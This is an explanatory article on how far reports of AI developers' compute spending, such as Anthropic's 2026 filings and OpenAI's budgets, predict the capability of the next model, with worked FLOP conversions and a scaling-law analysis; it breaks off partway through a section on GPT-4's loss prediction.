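# Training compute spending as evidence about the capability of the next AI model

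## Why a report of training spending might say something about the next model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text, which takes a great deal of computing. Developers pay billions of dollars a year for that computing, and the public often learns of the spending long before the model is released. Many readers conclude that if a developer is spending far more on its next model, that model will be far more capable. Forecasters are tempted to conclude the same, because the spending is often the only thing outsiders know about a model still in training.

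Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people commonly reasoned that higher training spending would produce a more capable model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Stanford audience in 2024 that "GPT-5 is going to be a lot smarter than GPT-4", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is the dumbest AI model*. By December 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, largely because of such predictions, the Wall Street Journal reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. Precedent also supported the reasoning, since OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute to train each numbered generation than the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5, the model GPT-5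 replaced and outperformed.

### How developers make a model, and where the computing goes

To build a model, developers first collect text, images and computer code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. This takes a lot of labour.

Pre-training comes next, and it has traditionally used most of the computing. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It predicts what follows a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which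 contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. Developers may show it worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. People can grade the attempts, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more computing for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques then made it worthwhile to use much more for post-training, to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps before they answer.

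The developer then builds the model into a product with a chat window, web search and filters, and releases it. Computing costs continue for as long as anyone uses the product, because every answer requires the model to run. Reasoning models need more computing per answer than their predecessors because they write out long intermediate steps.

A developer also uses a great deal of computing outside the training runs of its released models. Its researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for all model development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. Serving users cost the company roughly another $1.8 billion that year, according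 to Epoch AI's account of press reports.

Three terms distinguish these uses. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run or runs that produce a released model. *Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, failed runs and the final run. *Inference compute* is the compute needed to run a finished model. A headline about "AI spending" may refer to any or all of them. In an August 2025 interview for Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said of OpenAI's new capacity that "most of what we're building out at this point is the inference".

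### Why more compute has tended to give better models

Developers can use extra training compute to train a larger model, to train on more data, or both. A larger model has more connections for storing patterns, and more data exposes it to more examples, including rare ones. Every example passes through the whole network, so the compute needed grows with the product of model size and the amount of data. A model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, needs about four times as much compute.

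As developers have scaled up in this way, average prediction error on text the models have not seen, called *loss*, has fallen smoothly and fairly predictably. Models with lower loss also tend to have more useful skills, because much of what people write is hard to predict without some grasp of the subject. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that has only learned the style of sums.

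The returns diminish, however. Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, stated the developers' rule of thumb that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If going from one unit of compute to ten brought a certain gain, the same gain again would take a hundred units. Readers learn little from a report that a developer will spend "$2 billion more" unless they know what it spent last time.

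Statistical evidence supports a strong link between compute and performance, but with considerable scatter. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of the leading models' performance to compute, but across the whole sample compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after they allowed for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from one unit of compute as models at the 10th percentile got from 41.

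Compute behind the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, enough to outweigh most differences in efficiency. The compute gap between a model and its immediate successor is usually much smaller. If the successor gets ten times the compute, an ordinary difference in efficiency could cancel the gain or add an equal one. The 41-fold spread covers small models as well as large ones, so it may overstate the variation among flagships, but it is still a good reason not to treat one model's budget as a measure of its capability.

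Individual skills are harder to predict than loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped sharply once users prompted models to work step by step, rather than rising gradually as the models grew.

### What counts as "more capable"

A forecast needs a measure that someone can check afterwards, and the basic one is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but Epoch AI notes that most reach their ceiling within one to three years. Scores mislead when test questions have leaked into the training data, and good scores tend to overstate how useful a model is in ordinary work.

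The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

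METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and not how long a model can work unattended. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate its precision.

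### When a spending report is evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a visitor to a town thinks a bakery is equally likely to be good or ordinary, and then sees a queue outside. If good bakeries there have a queue on 60 mornings in 100 and ordinary ones on 20, the likelihood ratio is 3. The visitor's odds that the bakery is good rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Now suppose it is Sunday and no other bakery is open. Whether the bakery was good or ordinary, it would have a queue on 90 Sundays in 100, so the ratio is 1 and the visitor learns nothing about the bread from the same queue.

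The more developers raise their budgets regardless of how the next model is turning out, the weaker a report of rising spending is as evidence about that model. Forecasters need to consider how often high spending would have come before disappointing models, as well as how often it came before good ones.

How much a report of training spending says about the next model depends on which of three claims it is meant to support, and people easily confuse them. The most modest claim is that the next model will be better at all. This is close to certain before any spending is reported, partly because developers choose which models to release and what to call them. The Wall Street Journal's account of the GPT-5 project described executives deciding whether a model was smart enough to be called GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. A spending report therefore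 adds almost no evidence for this first claim.

It is more useful to claim that the next model will be better *by a given amount*, say ten points on the ECI or a doubling of the time horizon, than to claim that it will be "far more capable", which almost any result could satisfy. A report of training spending can help the reader assess the more specific claim, provided they can convert the dollars into a multiple of the previous model's training compute and that multiple into an expected gain.

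The most demanding claim is that the next model will be *better than already expected*. That expectation should come from a *trend forecast*, which extends the trend in measured performance without using news about spending. Developers' budgets were rising steeply over the same period, so the trend already reflects ordinary growth in spending. Only growth beyond the usual pace is a reason to forecast above it. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The tripling alone doesn't show that its next model will beat the trend, because the company's development spending had already risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

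A model can be much better than its predecessor without being better than the trend predicted. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and Epoch AI found that improvement consistent with the long-run trend.

### Two routes from spending to capability

Spending can be evidence about a model's capability because it helps cause that capability. Money buys or rents chips, some of the chips' operations go into the final training run, and a larger run lowers the model's loss and improves its skills. This effect doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but it does require every step. Money spent on serving customers does nothing directly for the next training run, and money spent on experiments helps only if the experiments find something.

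Spending can also reveal what the developer privately expects. Its staff have seen small-scale experiments, and perhaps a partly trained version of the model, that outsiders have not. If managers enlarge the budget because those results look good, outsiders can infer something about the results from the increase, much as they might infer a company's prospects from a director's purchase of its shares.

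How much a report of training spending tells us about the next model depends on what the managers would have done after poor results. At Stanford, Sam Altman was asked to imagine no particular limit. He said the bill could be anything from $500 million to $50 billion a year and added, "I don't care, I genuinely don't" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*). A developer who really felt that way would spend heavily whether results were good or bad, so the likelihood ratio would be near 1.

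It could even fall below 1. The Journal reported, in an excerpt on Slashdot, that by December 2024 OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the GPT-5 project, each costing around half a billion dollars, and that both fell short of its researchers' hopes. The total was high partly because the work was going badly, but an outsider who saw only the total might have taken it as a sign of confidence.

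The two routes also overlap. A developer may enlarge a run only because published evidence, available to outsiders too, leads it to expect a better model from more compute. Its confidence then reflects no private information, and a forecaster who has already counted the extra compute should not raise the forecast again because of that confidence.

Anyone using a spending report should therefore first work out what the money pays for, over what period, and how much training compute the next model is likely to get from it compared with the last. The next step is to estimate how much that increase would improve the model if methods stayed the same, and then to correct the estimate, because methods change and because a developer can also improve results by letting the finished model compute for longer. Only then is it worth asking whether the decision to spend reveals anything beyond the compute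 itself. Comparing earlier reports with the models that followed them shows how well this reasoning has worked. The last step is to compare the resulting estimate with a trend forecast, preferably one written down before the news arrived, and decide how far the report should change that forecast.

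## Working out how much training compute the reported money buys

Between December 2025 and November 2026, journalists and analysts put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion, nearly $10 billion and $895 billion. Each figure covers something different over a different period, and none is the cost of training one model. To use such figures, a forecaster has to find out what they cover, estimate how much of the money will go to the next model's final training run, convert that amount into arithmetic operations, and check that the chips will be working in time.

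### What a spending figure counts

Spending figures come in six main kinds: the cost of a final training run, a year's spending on research compute, a developer's total compute bill, capital expenditure on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, commitments to buy compute in future years, and money raised from investors. Anthropic is a useful example because it had to publish much of its accounts in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public.

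Developers seldom publish the cost of a final run, and reported "training" costs usually cover much more. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion that year training its models. Epoch AI takes this figure to cover all of Anthropic's research compute, not only its final runs. It calculates from the same report that Anthropic spent another $2.7 billion on inference, which leaves $2.9 billion of the year's $9.7 billion in expenses for salaries and everything else. The underlying figures were company projections from near the end of the year, so the final ones may differ a little.

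A total compute bill covers both research and inference. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's bill has been growing about threefold a year.

Computing bills are hard to compare between developers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. A difference between the two companies' bills may therefore be partly due to accounting.

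A company's bill can also grow faster than the amount of compute it buys if compute becomes more expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.86 billion. About $5.0 billion of that went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If short-term compute cost twice as much, and Anthropic had bought none of it in the second quarter, the amount of compute it bought would have grown by only about 32%. This example exaggerates the gap between the growth in spending and the growth in compute, since Anthropic had probably bought some short-term compute in the second quarter too.

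Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so most of the capital expenditure comes from the companies that own the chips. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of it on future capacity and on maintaining existing systems. Much of the resulting compute goes to other customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, shares the rest with other uses such as recommender systems. A rise in Google's capital expenditure is therefore weak evidence about the next Gemini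 model.

The largest figures are *compute commitments*, which are contracts or plans to buy computing in future years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Journalists drew different totals from it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 to an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. On the same day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

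A week later Anthropic amended the filing and gave its own total, $895.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total covered its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

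Anthropic's reported commitments rose by $328 billion in a week, from $567 billion in October to $895 billion in November, probably mostly because the two totals include different things. Forlini's $417 billion covers contracts of one to 20 years, which sound like leases, while Kahn's $475 billion covers cloud purchases. Together they come to $892 billion, close to Anthropic's own total, so the two journalists were probably counting mostly different contracts. The November total also leaves out $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Forlini seems to have included an earlier estimate of the same payments. The commitment to Google's cloud did clearly increase, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

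A fundraising round is even weaker evidence of what a developer spends on a training run, because the developer can spend the money on anything, over any number of years, and some of it may arrive only if the developer meets conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Investments and compute commitments can also be part of the same deal. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Adding the investment to the commitment could count some of the same money twice.

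### How much of the money goes into the final run

A useful starting point is Denain and Wu's estimate that about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) presents the same finding in terms of all of OpenAI's chips, most of which ran experiments rather than serving users or training released models. Researchers learn from experiments which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Experiments can improve the next model through better methods, but they add nothing to its training compute.

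The split between research and inference varies by developer. According to Epoch AI, research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year, and 95% of Z.ai's in the first six. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, have much less revenue than Anthropic. This suggests that inference takes a growing share of a developer's compute as it gains customers, so its total compute bill can rise faster than its research compute.

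Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some figures on how the company divides its research compute. Safety work took about 6% and AI-driven research about 12% in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure measures how much compute went into a final training run. A single week would be a poor guide anyway, because a developer uses its chips very differently during a large run than a month after it.

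A reported figure for research compute is worth checking against the company's total compute bill. Kahn gives $9.7 billion as Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's entire compute bill for those months at 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion for research and inference together. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

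A forecaster can use these shares and Anthropic's third-quarter bill to estimate roughly what final runs cost. If 60% of the $9.9 billion went to research, and a tenth of that went into final runs, they cost about $0.6 billion. At three-tenths, they cost about $1.8 billion. The one-tenth share is an estimate for another company two years earlier, before developers put so much computing into post-training. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that error would be much smaller than the error from treating the whole bill as training compute.

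A figure for the final run alone can understate what a developer spent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The estimate also leaves out salaries, and the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, the research compute would have cost about $56 million, though the ratio may have been quite different at a smaller company.

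Comparing the $5.6 million with an American developer's annual budget therefore exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. But DeepSeek did have an advantage, because V3 used about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best model that anyone could download, according to Epoch AI. The narrow $5.6 million figure is also the right one for estimating training compute.

### Converting dollars into operations

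Once a forecaster has a figure for the final run, the conversion is simple:

training FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations used to measure training compute. Dividing the money by the hourly price gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts these to chip-seconds. The peak is the chip's maximum calculation speed, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves on average. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, exchanging results with other chips and recovering from faults.

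The Wall Street Journal reported a cost of about $500 million for each large run in the GPT-5 project. For $500 million, a developer renting H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit for measuring AI computing, at $2.50 an hour would get 200 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed the run would perform about 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁶.

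DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the utilisation figure because DeepSeek published the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip-hours. The size and the amount of data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in those chip-hours, so the run achieved roughly a third of the peak, a little below the 40% in the example.

Most of OpenAI's computing power now comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. One of these, the B200, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as 2.25 H100s. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, but a forecaster can estimate the average price OpenAI pays from its accounts. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. If capacity grew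 at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI paid roughly $2 an hour for each. Chip rental prices have since risen by about 30%, which would bring the hourly price to $2.60 for an H100-equivalent, or $5.85 for a B200. At that price, $500 million buys 85 million B200-hours, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation.

This is almost the same as the H100 result. Each chip is more than twice as fast, but the higher rent cancels the gain. A developer's use of the latest chips is therefore no reason to raise a compute estimate based on spending, unless the chips also cost less per operation.

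Some developers pay much more. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The real price is lower because the deal also includes chips in the second data centre, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

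The table starts from the H100 example and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None ($2.50 an hour, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 40% utilisation) | 2.9 |
| Price of $2.00 an hour | 3.6 |
| Price of $5.70 an hour | 1.3 |
| Utilisation of 30% | 2.2 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.6 |
| Peak of 2 × 10¹⁵, from less precise 8-bit arithmetic | 5.8 |
| Only half of the $500 million pays for the final run | 1.4 |
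| Only a tenth of it does | 0.3 |

Price and utilisation together can change the compute estimate about fivefold, from 0.95 × 10²⁶ with the high price and low utilisation to 4.5 × 10²⁶ with the low price and high utilisation. Mistaking spending on research compute for the cost of a final run could change it tenfold. A forecaster with limited time should therefore prioritise finding out what the money pays for over refining the hourly price.

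The formula assumes that the developer rents its chips. Rent has to cover the chips, the building, electricity, staff, interest and the owner's profit. An owner can instead *amortise* the chips, or spread their price over the hours they will be in use. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors have committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If the TPUs provide similar compute per gigawatt, their purchase price comes to about $0.90 per H100-equivalent hour over the five-year lease, before interest, the building and electricity.

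When the reported money is capital expenditure, it is better to estimate training compute from the number of chips than from an hourly rent. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation. For 900,000 chips and a 100-day run, the result is about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Anthropic would use every chip for a single run. Dividing the purchase price by an hourly rent gives a meaningless answer. At $2.50 an hour, $34.5 billion would seem to buy nearly 14 billion chip-hours, but 900,000 chips can supply only about 2.2 billion in 100 days.

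For most forecasts, the ratio of the next model's compute to the last one's matters more than either amount. It is also easier to estimate, because some errors cancel. If utilisation was 30% for both models, a forecaster who assumed 40% for both would still get the right ratio. Changes between the two models in the price of computing, or in the share of money that goes into final runs, do affect the ratio. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a tripled budget a year later would normally buy nearly four times as much computing. If chip rents rose by 30% and the chips were no better, it would buy only 2.3 times as much.

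### When the compute arrives, and how much of it will

Chips can contribute to a model only if they are running before its training ends. A developer that plans to release a model in mid-2027, and allows three months for pre-training and three for post-training and testing, needs working chips by about January. Much of the capacity that Anthropic arranged in 2026 will come too late for such a model. For example, a group of banks and investment firms announced on 26 October that they would finance a $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips to Anthropic, but deliveries start only in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

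The $34.5 billion TPU purchase, part of a plan Anthropic announced in November 2025, shows roughly how long the delay usually is. Deliveries had begun by August 2026, and Epoch AI expected lenders to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrived. Installation takes more time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put new hardware to work in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. The whole process, from announcement to full capacity, will have taken about two years, and a model that depends on all the chips would appear some months after that.

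The timetable of payments is more useful than the total, which covers many years. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. The third-quarter bill was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, so the commitments for the next 12 months are about 80% higher. That increase is well below the recent fourfold annual growth, although Anthropic can buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter. Comparing the full $900.9 billion with the $6.8 billion compute bill for 2025 would misleadingly give an increase of more than a hundredfold.

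*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it. If the data centres are late, both the payments and the computing will be late. If customer demand disappoints, Anthropic will still have chips that it must pay for, and it could use them for research. Firm commitments therefore set a minimum for total compute but don't determine how it is divided between training and inference.

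About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining loans, buildings or permits, or is under contracts that a party has the right to terminate. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. These uncertainties are therefore minor for a model released in 2027 but serious for one released in 2029.

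Between May and October 2026, Anthropic arranged to rent up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029, according to Forlini. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that this would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Over a year, that is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Either company can withdraw on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. A forecaster can therefore count this capacity towards a training run that ends by March 2027, but it would be sensible to count only part of it for a run in 2028.

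Suppliers also have to borrow to build. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of loans was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its November 2025 plan, and investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the chips and data centres. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

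The study covers one fast-growing company, and lending conditions may have worsened since. The Bank of England has warned that debt used to pay for AI could add to risks in the financial system. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Elon Musk as writing in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with such companies to rent out computing, so he has an interest in saying this.

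Both warnings could be right without changing a forecast for the next model. Its developer will train it mostly on chips that are already running or whose owners have already borrowed the money to buy them. A credit shortage would mainly affect later models, especially by reducing capacity that depends on suppliers' future loans.

### Which reports track the next model's training compute most closely

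From the closest to the most distant, the kinds of report rank roughly as follows.

1. The cost of the final run, or better still its chip-hours. Price and utilisation usually leave an error of about a factor of two in either direction. Unfortunately developers tend to reveal this figure after they release the model, if at all.
2. A year's research compute. Its growth is a good guide as long as the share that goes into final runs stays steady, which outsiders can rarely check.
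3. The total compute bill. Listed companies publish it regularly, so it is easy to follow over time, but a surge in customers can raise it with no increase in training.
4. Capital expenditure by a developer that owns its data centres. The chips will serve several models and many users over several years, but their number does set an upper limit on the size of a run. A cloud company's capital expenditure belongs near the bottom of the list, because so much of the capacity goes to other customers.
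5. Multi-year compute commitments. The part that falls due before the next run ends helps to forecast the total compute bill. The headline total is almost useless for forecasting a single model.
6. A fundraising round. It makes a larger run affordable, but the developer may spend the money on salaries, customers or a model several generations away.

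## Estimating how much improvement more compute should bring

If the next model gets ten times the training compute of the last one and the developer changes nothing else, the best public evidence suggests a gain of about nine ECI points, with a range of roughly seven to eleven. That estimate comes from comparing smaller and larger models that one developer built in the same way. It builds on the older and firmer finding that a model's loss falls predictably as compute grows, though predicting useful skills from loss is much harder.

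### The scaling law and its history

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss follows a *power law*. Each time a developer multiplies the model's size by a given factor, the loss shrinks by about the same percentage. Details of the network's design affected the loss far less than its scale did.

Kaplan's group also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion *parameters* (the adjustable strengths of the connections in the network), and DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion. Developers trained both on about 300 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

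The advice turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found, from training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models, whatever the length of the run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

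To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad test of knowledge, so the same amount of compute had produced a clearly better model.

They summarised their results in a formula:

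L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training text. These two terms make up the *reducible loss*. Researchers choose the constants E, A, B, a and b to match the losses they measured. The original values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

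### What ten times the compute does to loss

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute is about 6 × N × D. The best split of a budget is the one where shifting a little compute from size to data, or back, would leave the loss unchanged. In symbols, this condition is

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The two reducible terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, so they shrink by the same factor as the budget grows. If ten times the compute multiplies N by n and D by d, then nᵃ = dᵇ and n × d = 10. Solving these gives n = 10^(b/(a+b)), and each term shrinks by a factor of 10^(ab/(a+b)).

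With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, a tenfold increase in compute makes the model 2.8 times larger and trains it on 3.5 times as much text. Each term of the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 10^0.154, or 1.42, so the reducible loss falls by about 30%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the constants by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original formula matched these points poorly, partly because the fitting program stopped too early and partly because Hoffmann's group rounded the exponents in print. The table compares the two fits, using Chinchilla's size and data as the starting point.

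| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponents, a and b | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share that ten times the compute removes | 30% | 34% |
| Resulting fall in loss | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The percentage depends little on the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a third set of constants to a different collection of text, and these give 33%. Shifting both refitted exponents up or down by their standard error gives 32% or 35%. The floor matters more, because the refit's higher floor leaves less loss to remove, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of it but a smaller amount.

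Developers often depart from the best split on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run. This choice has only a modest effect on the estimate. Under the refit, the tenfold increase would still remove 27% of Chinchilla's reducible loss if it all went into data, and 29% if it all went into model size.

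Extrapolating to much larger amounts of compute is riskier. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train, and a $500 million run today would take roughly 500 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula was accurate for the models used to fit it, but became less accurate for larger models as the gap in compute widened. The formula is therefore better for estimating the relative gain from another tenfold increase in compute than for predicting the exact loss of a frontier model.

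### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted skill

The refit puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, which means the model typically gives a probability of about 13.9% to the token that actually comes next. Ten times the compute would raise this to about 14.6%. Nobody could tell from those two numbers how many more programming problems the larger model would solve.

OpenAI tried to predict both GPT-4's loss and its skill before training finished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a formula fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

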